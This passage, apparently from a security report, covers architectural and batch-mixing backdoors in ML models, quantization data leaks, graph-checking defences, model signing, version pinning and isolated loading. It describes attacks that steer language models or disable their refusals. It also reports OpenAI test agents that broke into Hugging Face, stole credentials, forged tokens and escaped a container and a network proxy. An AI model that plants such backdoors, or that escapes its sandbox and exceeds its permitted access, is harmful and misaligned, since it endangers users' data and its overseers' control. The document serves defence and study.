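### Why servers process requests together

A single request rarely makes full use of an expensive processor, so servers use batched inference. They collect requests from several users, stack them into one array, run the model once on the whole array and send each user their part of the result.

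The users' data should never mix during processing. In a matrix multiplication, for example, each user's data occupies its own rows of the array, and the model multiplies every row by the same weights, so each row of the result depends only on those weights and the matching row of the input. If every operation in the graph keeps users apart like this, the model has non-interference, meaning that no user's input affects another user's output.

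In practice, a user's answer can still change with the number of other requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order in which a server adds numbers changes with the batch size, so the results differ slightly, sometimes enough to change an answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. These differences depend on how busy the server is and don't carry the content of anyone else's request.

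Some servers avoid the problem with batch-invariant software, which gives a request exactly the same result in any batch. This software does not protect against a backdoor that mixes users' data, because it would execute the backdoor's instructions as precisely as any others. Xin and colleagues assume that each output is mathematically a function of its own input, and such a backdoor makes this assumption false.

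### Reading, replacing and steering answers

Küchler and colleagues showed that adding a few operations to a model's graph can break the separation between users. As in other architectural backdoors, a detector looks for a trigger, but here the trigger makes the model move data from one user's position in the batch to another's. They built three versions of the backdoor for Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model.

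| Attack | What the attacker gets | What the victim gets |
|---|---|---|
| Get | The victim's answer | The normal answer |
| Set | Control of the victim's answer | The answer to the attacker's request |
| Steer | Influence over the victim's answer | An altered answer, such as a refusal or a threat |

Suppose a clinic and an attacker both use a company's language model. The clinic asks it to summarise a patient's notes, and the attacker's request, which contains the trigger, is processed in the same batch. In a get attack, the attacker receives the patient's summary. The clinic receives the same summary, so it has no reason to suspect anything. The server also works correctly, since it returns the result in each batch position to the user whose request was in that position.

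The get and set attacks work every time the trigger activates, because they only copy data. Steering is less reliable. In one test, the researchers tried to make the model tell users that it had to report them to a security team. The success rate ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on where in the network they made the change. The unaltered model produced such a message 2% of the time.

The get attack reveals only the model's answer to the victim, but steering can make the model repeat the victim's question before answering it, so an attacker who can see the answer also gets the question. For a clinic or a law firm, the question may well be more sensitive than the answer.

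The attack works only if the altered model runs on a server with several users and the attacker is one of them, so it doesn't threaten someone who runs the model alone on a laptop. Küchler and colleagues consider an attacker who tampers with the model before a company downloads it, an employee with access to the company's models, and an untrustworthy hosting provider.

The attacker also can't choose who shares the batch. Küchler and colleagues assume that the server assigns positions at random, or at least without regard to what the requests contain. An attacker who wanted one particular patient's records would therefore have to be very lucky, but one who wanted any valuable data could keep sending requests and collect whatever came back.

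### The Batch Isolation Checker

Küchler and colleagues also built a defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, which analyses an ONNX graph before anyone deploys it. It doesn't search for triggers. Instead, it works out which users' inputs could influence each number in the output:

1. It labels every number in the input with the user it belongs to, such as 1 for the first user and 2 for the second. The model's weights belong to nobody and get a neutral label.
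2. It follows the labels through the graph, using a rule for each operation to work out the labels of the results.
3. It checks that each user's part of the output carries only that user's label.

A complete list of the users who influenced each number would take a lot of memory, because a large model's arrays are huge and any combination of users might influence any number. The checker therefore keeps only the smallest and largest label. When an operation combines a number labelled (a, b) with one labelled (c, d), the result gets the label:

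(min(a, c), max(b, d))

A number that depends only on user 1 has the label (1, 1). If users 1, 2 and 3 all influenced a number, its label is (1, 3). This label doesn't show whether user 2 was involved, but its two different values are enough to prove that more than one user was. The neutral label, (+∞, −∞), leaves any label it is combined with unchanged. Once a number mixes data from different users, combining it with other numbers can't make the two values in its label equal again, because the first value never rises and the second never falls.

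Suppose user A has label 1 and sends the numbers 3 and −1, and user B has label 2 and sends 5 and 2. The table shows the result of each of three operations applied to these numbers in sequence.

| Operation | A's numbers | A's label | B's numbers | B's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3, −1 | (1, 1) | 5, 2 | (2, 2) |
| Replace negative numbers with 0 | 3, 0 | (1, 1) | 5, 2 | (2, 2) |
| Take the maximum of each user's numbers | 3 | (1, 1) | 5 | (2, 2) |
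| Take the maximum across the batch | 5 | (1, 2) | 5 | (1, 2) |

Replacing negative numbers is an element-wise operation, which treats each number individually, so the labels stay separate. They also stay separate when the model takes the maximum of each user's own numbers, but taking the maximum across the batch mixes them. User A now has the number 5, which came from user B, and the checker rejects the model because the smallest and largest labels in A's output differ.

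The checker must also compare the labels with the user who will receive the output. If a graph replaced all of A's data with a copy of B's, the label in A's position would be (2, 2), and its two values would equal each other but refer to B.

The checker can detect a backdoor that stays inactive during ordinary tests, because it doesn't need a request that activates the copying. If the content of some request could make the graph copy user B's data into user A's position, B's label appears in A's output. The checker also tracks indirect influence, such as one user's input determining which data the model selects for another.

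Most of the rules are simpler than the operations they describe. For matrix multiplication, the checker combines the labels of all the numbers that contribute to each result. When an operation only rearranges an array, the checker rearranges the labels in the same way. It marks random numbers specially because a later operation might use one to select which data to copy, in which case the checker has to account for every possible choice.

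This caution can cause false alarms. For example, if a graph multiplied B's number by zero and added the result to A's, A's number would not change but would carry both labels. A rejection therefore means only that the model may leak data, while a pass proves that the graph keeps users apart under the conditions tested.

### What a survey of public models found

Küchler and colleagues tried the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a large collection on Hugging Face. In May 2025 it had 546 repositories, and they used the 519 whose licences were permissive enough. Many repositories contained several versions of one model at different numerical precisions. They kept two kinds of version, which left 1,680 files totalling about a terabyte.

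| Result | Files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leaks for the tested input sizes | 361 | 21% |
| Leaking between users | 269 | 16% |
| No verdict | 1,050 | 63% |

The files without a verdict could be safe or unsafe. The researchers had to download each file, check that it was a valid ONNX model, fix the size of every array, find out whether the model used batching and confirm that they had a rule for each operation. A file could drop out at any of these stages. Some of the 1,050 may not process several users' inputs together, in which case this kind of leak can't occur.

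Passing the validity check is only weak evidence that a model is safe. ONNX (2026), the project behind the format, states in its security documentation that its validation tools work only on a best-effort basis.

Setting the array sizes should be easier for a company checking its own model than it was in the survey. Many ONNX files leave the batch size and text length open until someone runs the model, so the researchers assigned values based on the input names and checked special cases by hand. Engineers who deploy a model already have to know these sizes.

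The analysis took less than 30 minutes on a rented server without a graphics processor, even for the largest models. Leaking models took longer because the checker recorded every problem it found, but a user who only wants to know whether a model leaks could stop at the first. The analysis doesn't slow down the model's answers, since a company can run it before deployment.

Among the 630 files with a verdict, 43% leaked, though nothing suggests anyone planted a backdoor in them. Küchler and colleagues traced the leaks to DynamicQuantizeLinear, a standard ONNX compression operation that makes models run faster. The 43% isn't a good estimate for models in general, because the survey deliberately included versions that use this kind of compression.

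### How an ordinary optimisation leaks data

Quantization stores numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time. DynamicQuantizeLinear converts each array to whole numbers from 0 to 255 while the model is running. To choose the step between neighbouring values, it finds the smallest and largest numbers in the entire array, which includes every user's data:

step = (largest − smallest) / 255

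Suppose user A's data includes the number 0.5, and the whole batch ranges from 0 to 2. The step is about 0.0078, and 0.5 rounds to 64 steps, or 0.502. If user B's data contains a 10, the step grows to about 0.039, and A's number rounds to 13 steps, or 0.510. A's result therefore depends partly on the largest number in B's data.

Unlike the rounding differences described earlier, this change depends on the content of another user's request as well as on the batch size. Küchler and colleagues thought it might be difficult to exploit, but *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) later showed that an attacker could recover other users' text from it, at least in the laboratory.

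The tests used three small language models, with between 1 million and 135 million parameters, in batches of one attacker and one victim. In attempts that finished within four hours, the attacker identified 99.6% to 100% of the victim's tokens in texts of up to 20 tokens. For the two larger models, 96 and 88 out of 100 attempts finished in that time. The smallest model was trained on children's stories, and only 12 attempts finished on text from Wikipedia and 8 on news articles.

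The attack also worked on classifiers of handwritten digits, but only if the attacker already had a collection of pictures that included the victim's. In the two deeper networks, it then picked out the victim's picture every time. When the victim's picture wasn't in the collection, the attacker could do little better than guess which digit it showed.

A real service would be harder to attack because it usually combines more than two requests and its answers contain other small variations. Foerster and colleagues sent the same short prompt to a commercial service 20 times, with random choice turned off, and the probabilities it returned still varied. They did not steal data from a working service, so the 269 files don't show that anyone has lost data, though they are a reason to change a setting.

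The safe setting calculates a separate range for each token, so no user's numbers affect another's. Many programs that serve language models use this setting, partly because it is more accurate and can be faster. But in the study, the shared range was the default in one mode of vLLM and in the dynamic quantization tools of PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX files. SGLang, another program for serving language models, offered the shared range as an option. A company can therefore create this leak itself by compressing a clean model with these default settings.

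### What the proof does not cover

A proof applies only to the input sizes that the checker analysed. An attacker could design a backdoor that works only when the batch contains exactly eight requests, and an analysis with four requests would miss it. Küchler and colleagues therefore advise companies to check every version they deploy. The checker can't yet handle models in which the size of an array depends on the content of a request, or operations it has no rule for.

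The proof is also limited to the model's graph and doesn't cover the compiled program that runs. Küchler and colleagues assume that the compiler translates the graph faithfully and that the server returns each result to the right user. If either assumption is wrong, users' data can mix even though the model passed the check.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, showed that data can leak between users even when the model is clean. They used an old flaw in vLLM to run code on the server and changed how it looked up the stored data for each conversation. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves at the same moment, and the model greeted both as Alice. Checking the model's graph could not have revealed the problem, because the researchers had altered only the server.

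Their defence, GIFT, tracks ownership while the server runs. A small trusted program records which user owns each block of memory on the graphics processor, refuses operations that would mix different users' data, and encrypts each result with its owner's key. This should also limit some backdoors, because an attacker who received Bob's data would not have Bob's key. GIFT reduced the number of requests a server could handle by at most about 5%, or by up to 10.7% in a version that also protects users from the company that runs the machine. Shi and colleagues still had to write some of the rules by hand, and GIFT does not check whether the answers are correct.

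Servers can also leak data that they save between requests. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes tests in which one client of a shared llama.cpp server restored another client's saved session in all 200 attempts. The server required a valid key but did not check whose session the key belonged to. The Batch Isolation Checker assumes that the server handles such saved data correctly. It also ignores response times, which can reveal something about other users' requests.

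The checker can't detect a backdoor that affects only the user who sends the trigger. An image classifier with a hidden checkerboard detector would pass, because each wrong answer depends on a single user's picture. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz and colleagues) shows that a graph edit can also switch off a language model's refusals, and this attack need not involve any other user's data.

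## Finding and disabling architectural backdoors

To deal with the architectural backdoors that the Batch Isolation Checker can't detect, a defender has to find the hidden operations or run the model without them.

### Reading the code

The obvious way to look for a backdoor is to read the code that defines the network. Langford and colleagues tested how well this works with 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate student and five doctoral candidates.

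In the first part, participants spent a minute reading the code of each of two networks, then chose the one they preferred. In 36 of these comparisons one network had a backdoor, and participants chose it 12 times (33%). They mostly cited simplicity, familiarity or coding style, and the few who noticed the backdoor's code dismissed it. The two networks in a pair had different designs, such as AlexNet and ResNet, so the 33% also depends on which designs people liked.

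In the second part, the researchers warned participants that the code might contain a backdoor and gave them two minutes per network.

| Backdoored network | Times viewed | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 11 |

These counts give the published detection rate of 37%. Elsewhere, Langford and colleagues report 10 successes out of 55, or 18%, and don't explain why this count is 10 and the other 11. The 55 includes 25 viewings of clean networks, which had no backdoor to find, so 37% is the more meaningful rate.

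Participants also suspected harmless code in 10 of the 25 viewings of clean networks. Across the whole study, they most often suspected standard code that downloads trained weights, followed by code that rescales a picture's colours with fixed numbers. Langford and colleagues consider the sample too small for statistical inference. Childress and colleagues cite the 37% as the rate for professional reviewers, but the participants were students.

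In July 2026, Briglia and colleagues published a similar study with 11 students, ten of them doctoral, and three people from industry. Each participant received a clean and a backdoored version of the code for two models that work with pictures and text, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The backdoor made up 1 to 1.5% of each altered file. Before participants were told that there might be a backdoor, 8 of the 14 preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL, and 10 preferred the backdoored version of BLIP. After being told, they had five more minutes to look. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

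This sample is also small, but the task was easier than a real review because participants did not have to work out which of many files to read and had the clean version next to the altered one. A program that compares text files would have listed the changed lines in seconds, so automatic comparison looks more promising than careful reading.

Language models may also be better reviewers than people. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues showed the six backdoored networks to two free chatbots, Google's Bard and ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and asked whether anything looked suspicious. Bard identified three of the backdoors. ChatGPT identified none, though it noticed an odd character in one and suggested it might be a typo. Both also flagged harmless parts of clean networks as suspicious. Current models are far better at reading code, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Because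 a model that flags everything would catch every backdoor, any new test should also include clean networks.

### Inspecting the graph

A model's computational graph shows the operations it performs, while names in the code can be misleading. The table shows a much simplified image classifier with a hidden branch.

| Step | Operation | Input | Learned weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolution | The picture | Yes |
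| 2 | Convolution | Result of step 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Addition | Results of steps 1 and 2 | No |
| 4 | Several fixed calculations | The picture | No |
| 5 | Final layer | Result of step 3 | Yes |
| 6 | Addition | Results of steps 4 and 5 | No |

Step 3 is part of a skip connection, which carries data past a layer and adds it back afterwards. Skip connections are harmless and common, and every ResNet has them. Steps 4 and 6 are the backdoor, which processes the picture separately and adds its result to the class scores.

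Netron, a free program, draws a model's graph so that a person can look for separate routes. A skip connection and a backdoor can look alike in the drawing, because each is a line that leaves the main route and rejoins it at an addition. Langford and colleagues cite YOLOv5, a harmless model with a section that looks a lot like a backdoor. Large graphs are also hard to check by eye, because a backdoor may add only a few operations to thousands of others. Torchviz shows only the parts with learned weights, so it would leave out most architectural backdoors.

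A defender can narrow the search by tracing where the raw picture goes, because a trigger detector that works with any weights has to read either the picture or other data with a known meaning. A clean version of this classifier would send the picture only to the first convolution, so the backdoor's separate route stands out. The skip connection doesn't stand out, because it carries the output of the first convolution, whose meaning depends on the learned weights. Class scores also have a known meaning, so the defender has to check what happens to them after the final layer. The GoogLeNet backdoor in the user study read only those scores, and only one of the eight people who viewed it found it.

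Tracing would miss a detector like Küchler and colleagues', which is built for one trained model and reads that model's internal values instead of the picture.

Langford and colleagues also suggest a strict, easily applied rule that rejects any graph in which several operations without learned weights follow one another, since an exact detector usually needs such a chain. The rule would reject step 4 but accept the skip connection, which involves a single addition. It would also reject some harmless designs, such as Mish, a function made of several fixed operations that some networks apply between layers. Defenders can put these designs on an allowlist. A denylist of suspicious combinations would not work, because an attacker can build the same logic gate in too many ways. The rule could still miss a detector whose fixed numbers look like the learned weights of an ordinary layer.

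To avoid having to judge whether an operation looks suspicious, the defender can export a graph from trusted code for the same architecture and list the differences. The skip connection appears in both graphs, so only steps 4 and 6 need an explanation. Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep a specification of the intended architecture for such comparisons.

They also warn that graph inspection often misses backdoors whose parts are scattered through the network. This is a fair criticism of searching for suspicious shapes, but a complete comparison with a clean reference graph would list the extra operations wherever they were. Getting an exact reference is harder. Export tools merge and reorder operations to make a model faster, so the same clean model can produce different graphs if the tool's version or settings differ. The defender therefore needs to know how the uploader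 exported the model.

Nobody knows how often each of these methods fails. In a 2025 survey, Childress and colleagues found no mainstream collection of test models with detailed labels for architectural backdoors.

### Loading the weights into trusted code

If a trusted implementation of the architecture exists, the user can remove any hidden branch, without having to find it, by loading the weights into that implementation. The user downloads the safetensors weights and the settings, builds the network with an established library, loads the weights and measures the accuracy on ordinary data.

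Loading a file's weights into a trusted network can reveal an attack. Briglia and colleagues' backdoor stores its steering vector alongside the model's ordinary weights. The trusted network has no place for this vector, so PyTorch's `load_state_dict` would report an unexpected name. Harmless leftover entries can cause the same message, so it is a reason to investigate but not proof of a backdoor.

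The accuracy test matters because weights can load into the wrong network without an error. For example, two common versions of ResNet downsample the data in different convolutions, but their weights have the same shapes. Weights trained for one version could therefore load into the other and produce less accurate predictions.

This remedy is not always possible:

- A new design may exist only in the uploader's code. An engineer could write a fresh version from the published description, but that takes time and skill.
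- The uploader may provide only an optimised graph. If the export tool has merged layers or compressed the weights, they may no longer fit the original architecture.
- A company that uses a model through an online service usually can't get the weights.

When there is no trusted version, the user can try to cut the suspicious branch out of the graph. Childress and colleagues advise checking the model's accuracy afterwards and looking for further branches if the attack still partly works. Testing whether the attack still works requires knowing the trigger. Cutting out a branch that also does useful work would damage the model.

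### Disrupting or detecting the trigger

Langford and colleagues also tried to disable backdoors without finding them. They placed a small trainable layer before the model to remix the colour values of each pixel, and another after it to recombine the class scores. Since the attacker doesn't know what these layers will learn, the trigger may reach the detector in a form that doesn't activate it. The researchers report that this at least partly disabled the backdoors they tested, with little or no loss of accuracy.

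Even a small distortion can be enough. The checkerboard detector, for example, is sensitive to contrast. But the backdoor is still in the model, and a detector that tolerates some distortion might still respond. An attacker who can send many pictures could also search for a new pattern that works. The method is hard to apply to text, because a language model receives each piece of text as a whole number, and even a slight change to that number would change the word.

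A defender can also search for the trigger by trying many inputs. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the defender could try each one and might well find a one-token trigger. But there are 10 billion possible ordered two-token triggers, and if the backdoor's detector responds only to an exact match, the defender can't tell when a guess is close.

Briglia and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks the model while it runs. Neighbouring layers usually have similar internal values, but a steering vector disrupts this similarity when the trigger activates the vector. The monitor measures how similar each layer's values are to the next layer's and compares the results with those for harmless inputs.

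| Model | Triggered inputs detected | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 92.4% | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL | 100% | 2.6% |

The researchers then worked out which part of the input contributed most to each alarm. For Qwen3-VL, this was the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases, so a single alarm could expose the trigger.

The false alarms are a problem for a busy service. At the lower rate, the monitor would wrongly flag about 2,600 of 100,000 harmless requests a day. It also can't find a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger, and it would probably miss one that changes only the final scores. Briglia and colleagues warn that an attacker could make the disturbance harder to detect by spreading it over several layers.

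### What commercial scanners flag

By April 2025, Protect AI had flagged 352,000 issues on Hugging Face. Some were suspected architectural backdoors, but the company gives no separate number for them, so the total does not show how many models have a hidden branch.

The rule PAIT-ONNX-200 flags these backdoors in ONNX files. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* explains that such a backdoor is typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. It states that a flagged model contains a backdoor and advises users to view the graph in Netron or contact the model's creator. The shape of the graph is not enough to conclude that a model contains a backdoor, because harmless models can have parallel paths too.

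Childress and colleagues name one flagged file, SoccerTwos.onnx, a model trained to play a simple football game. Several people have uploaded their own versions. Hugging Face's *vldnechai / poca-SoccerTwos* and *Antiraedus / poca-SoccerTwos*, from different users, both show a "suspicious" label on ONNX files and a "safe" label on the matching PyTorch files. The "safe" labels don't settle whether the models have backdoors, because a PyTorch file that holds only weights has no graph for the rule to check. The rule also flagged models for two other games, in Palo Alto Networks' *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* and *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget*.

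These users probably used the same training software, which exports models with a harmless path that resembles a backdoor. For example, a game might pass a list of forbidden moves directly to the network's last step. It is unlikely that all these users planted backdoors in models that play simple games. A compromised export tool could produce the same pattern, but comparing the models with a fresh export from a trusted copy of the software would show whether that had happened.

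Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* reports that the rule flagged a model in Nvidia's repository in July 2026. The flag is much more likely a false alarm than an attack by Nvidia on its users.

Confirming that a flagged branch is a backdoor requires finding an input that activates it and changes the model's answer. Childress and colleagues knew of no public analysis that had done this, and they call the flagged models suspicious rather than confirmed. Elsewhere in their survey they describe Protect AI's findings as confirmed, but "suspicious" fits the evidence better.

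JFrog, another security company, has a similar category of alert. Its *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* describes the threat but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Users can therefore treat a flag as a reason to compare the graph with a reference, but the absence of a flag is little assurance that the model is safe.

### Backdoors that appear after inspection

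Checking a model's source code does not rule out a backdoor, because a tampered compiler can add a hidden branch while translating the model for a particular machine. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, a demonstration of this attack in which the source code contains no trace of the backdoor. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described the same problem for ordinary software in 1984.

Loading the weights into trusted code doesn't help if a tampered compiler then adds a backdoor, as in ImpNet. Inspecting the compiler's output can reveal the added branch, but only if the defender can compare it with output from a compiler they trust. Random testing would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because only an extremely specific input triggers it.

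A compiler that nobody has tampered with can also activate a backdoor hidden in the weights. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) exploited the optimisations that companies use to run language models faster. These change the order or precision of the arithmetic, which alters the results very slightly. The researchers adjusted a model's weights to amplify these differences, so that a trigger word worked only with optimisation switched on. A company that tested the model without optimisation would see normal answers even if it tried the trigger.

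Wang and colleagues tested seven language models with three kinds of optimisation. The attack's average success rate was between 62% and 95%, depending on the kind, and some combinations reached 100%. Reading the source code or comparing graphs can't reveal this attack, because the attacker changes only the weights, which trusted code would load like any others. The best of the three defences they tried reduced the success rate to at most 2%. Companies can also make the attack harder to hide by testing the model with the optimisation settings they will use for customers.

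## Signing, version pinning and isolation

Scanners and graph checks depend on someone recognising an attack, but other controls do not. A team can verify that it has exactly the files it meant to get, and it can load them on a machine with little for malicious code to steal.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, the most common kind, produces a 256-bit number, usually displayed as 64 characters. For a file that contains only the letters `abc`, the hash begins with ba7816bf, and changing one letter gives an unrelated result. An attacker can easily forge the CRC32 checksums in a PyTorch archive, but there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

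If a team records a model's hash and later computes the same hash from the file, the file has not changed. This check is only as trustworthy as the recorded hash, and someone who can replace a model on a website can usually also replace the hash displayed next to it.

A digital signature ties the hash to a person or organisation. The publisher signs with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that whoever controls the key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the bytes are harmless. A criminal can sign malware, and an honest developer can sign a model that learned a backdoor from poisoned web pages.

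It also matters who signs. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) compares the public registries from which programmers download software packages. When a registry signs whatever its users upload, the signature protects against tampered copies on other servers. But if an attacker uses a stolen access token to upload a release, the registry signs it too.

Some registries add provenance attestations, which are signed statements about where a file came from. An attestation can name the source code, its exact version and the automated process that built the file. This exposes a file built on an attacker's laptop, but an attacker who takes over the build process can still publish a malicious file with a valid attestation.

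### One signature for a whole repository

A model repository has many files, and an attacker needs to change only one. If the publisher signs each file separately, an attacker could also combine signed files from different versions, such as new weights with old settings.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, uses one signature to cover all of a model's files. The signing program lists every file with its hash in a manifest and then signs the manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

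For Microsoft's *resnet-50*, the manifest would include all four copies of the weights, the settings and the README. According to CERN's *model-signing 1.1.1*, the program verifies a model by checking the signature, recomputing every file's hash and comparing the results with the manifest. If someone has altered pytorch_model.bin, its hash no longer matches, and changing the manifest to fit would break the signature. The same check detects changes to a chat template or a Python module. It shows that the publisher signed all four copies of the weights, but not that the copies contain the same weights.

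Publishers can sign with their own keys or a company certificate, but they have to keep a private key safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, ties the signature to a login instead. The publisher logs in, for example with a Google account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account's email address and records the event in a public, append-only log.

Whoever verifies the model has to specify which signer they expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. The criminals behind the fake OpenAI repository could have signed it with their own account and produced a valid signature. The check would have failed only for users who required OpenAI's identity and had learned it from a source other than the repository.

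A thief with the publisher's login could sign a second version of a model and send it to selected victims. The public log would contain both signings, so the publisher could discover the theft, but only by watching the log. Google (2025) therefore overstates the log's protection when it argues that the log ensures every user gets the exact same model.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA uses OMS to sign all the models it hosts in its NGC Catalog. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the standard, reports that Google's Kaggle, a hub for datasets and models, is adopting it too. IBM provides signatures for its Granite language models but still calls the feature experimental. It tells users to make sure, before they verify their copy of a model, that nobody has added, removed or changed any files in it.

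Signing is far from routine outside these companies. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reported in April that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from or whether it was later changed.

The toolkit in that report can partly substitute for a signature when a model has none. It compares the settings of two models and, if those are inconclusive, looks for similarities in their weights that survive fine-tuning. A company can use it to test an uploader's claim that a model derives from a well-known one. The test doesn't show whether the uploaded model is safe, because a poisoned version of the well-known model would also pass.

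Maruseac and colleagues plan to extend OMS beyond files, working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, to add details such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used. CoSAI approved its own guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025. A signed list of sources would help users find affected models after someone discovers a poisoned dataset, though it would still be the publisher's own account of the training.

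### Why a repository name is not an identity

A name such as `microsoft/resnet-50` identifies a repository on the hub but doesn't fix its contents. The owner can change the files at any time, and so can anyone who steals the owner's password or token.

Names can also mislead people about who owns an account. *Organization confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an organisation account under a company's name. Company employees found the account, believed it was official and joined it.

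A user can pin a model to an exact revision to avoid unannounced changes. Hugging Face gives every saved version of a repository a commit ID, a 40-character hash that depends on the files. Loading functions in Transformers accept this ID through the `revision` option and otherwise fetch the newest version on the main branch. Branch names and tags are not exact pins, because a branch moves with every update and an owner can move a tag such as "v1.0".

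Pinning also closes the gap between check and download that affected Diffusers, because both requests then refer to the same version. The user still relies on the hub to send the right files for that version, but a team that records its own SHA-256 hashes can check the files itself.

Pinning preserves a file whether or not it is malicious. Someone who pinned an early version of one of the Mir2k models, for example, would still have the trojan on disk. Pinning gives a team time to examine a version, but each update needs the same examination.

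### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability, looking for solutions to the test. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

The official accounts report no altered model. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. The company's fuller timeline from 27 July, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed and states that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

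OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Agents also modified a private source code repository and proposed a change to it, which nobody merged or released. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* against reading "no unauthorized package shipped" as "no write access existed".

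An intruder who controls a hub's storage could replace a model's weights and the displayed hash together. The new weights would not match the publisher's signature if it was made with a key that the hub never held. A signature from the hub itself would be weaker evidence. The agents obtained the signing material for some of Hugging Face's access tokens and forged a working token, so they might also have obtained a model-signing key stored in the same place.

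As the 14 user accounts show, an attacker with a stolen token can upload a new version as the owner, which is easier than breaking into the hub. The new version would lack the owner's signature unless the attacker had also stolen the signing key or login. Signing protects only users who require a signature, since the attacker can delete the old one.

Independent hashes are also useful after an intrusion. A team that had recorded a model's hashes in June could check the files against them in August without relying on anyone's assurances. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, reports that Hugging Face checked its own software in a similar way and found that the published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. That check also matters to model users, because a signature on a model does not protect against an altered copy of the library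 that loads it.

### Loading a model in isolation

Isolation limits what code in a model file can reach, in case the file is malicious. The July intrusion shows why each part of the arrangement matters.

The machine that loads the model should hold no credentials. In the first successful attack on Hugging Face's dataset machines, a specially made dataset caused a machine to return its own local files without running any code, and those files included environment variables that contained production credentials. Later, agents also took the temporary credentials that a cloud provider gives to each machine, so a team using a rented server has to block access to those as well as delete its own.

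The machine should also have no outbound network connection while it loads the file. Allowing connections only to trusted sites gives much weaker protection. On Hugging Face's machines, the agents' control program fetched new commands every five seconds from a dataset hosted on Hugging Face. OpenAI's test environment allowed outbound connections only through a proxy for installing software packages, and the agents exploited an unknown flaw in that proxy to reach the internet (OpenAI, 2026). A team should therefore download the model and install the necessary software, then disconnect the machine before loading the file.

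The loading program should run with few privileges, preferably in a virtual machine. Many teams use containers, which separate programs from one another but share the kernel, the core of the operating system. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that "Containers don't contain". On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's own systems used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take over the machine running it. OpenAI responded by requiring small virtual machines, each with its own kernel, and at first blocked all outbound connections.

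Finally, the team should use the machine for only one model and then delete it, along with any program that the model's code installed. Reusing the machine would let a malicious model affect the next one.

These measures contain most of the harms that load-time code can cause, such as stolen passwords, reverse shells and attacks on other machines, but they can't make the results trustworthy. If a team converts a pickle file to safetensors in isolation, malicious code in the file can still plant a backdoor in the weights before the team saves them.

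Malicious code that stays inactive during an isolated test may still run in production. A production server has real users' data and usually needs network access, so the code could do far more damage there. Taking only the converted safetensors file into production is safer.

A backdoor in the model's own computation needs no passwords or network connection, so isolation has no effect on it.

### A worked case

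Suppose a recycling company wants a classifier that recognises types of waste. A research group offers one as an ONNX file, along with a pickle checkpoint and two Python files that define the network. The group describes the architecture as a standard ResNet-50.

The team first gets the group's signing identity from the university's website and downloads an exact revision without loading anything. The signature covers only the ONNX file, leaving the checkpoint and the Python code unsigned. This is an easy mistake to make, since PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* gives commands for signing either a whole folder or a single ONNX file. The team asks for a signature on the complete folder, verifies it and records the hashes.

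The architecture is supposedly standard, so the team doesn't need the custom code. It leaves `trust_remote_code` off and uses the ResNet-50 from an established library. If the network had been a new design, someone would have had to read the Python files and run them only in isolation.

The checkpoint is still useful for its weights. The team scans it, copies it to a disposable virtual machine with no network connection and opens it there with an up-to-date weights-only loader. If the scanner flags the file or the loader rejects it, the team can ask the group for a safetensors copy. In this case the file loads, and the team saves the weights as safetensors and deletes the machine.

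Next, the team loads these weights into the library's ResNet-50. All the names match, and the accuracy on the company's own pictures is as good as the group promised. A hidden branch in the Python files or the ONNX graph can't affect this network, because the team used neither.

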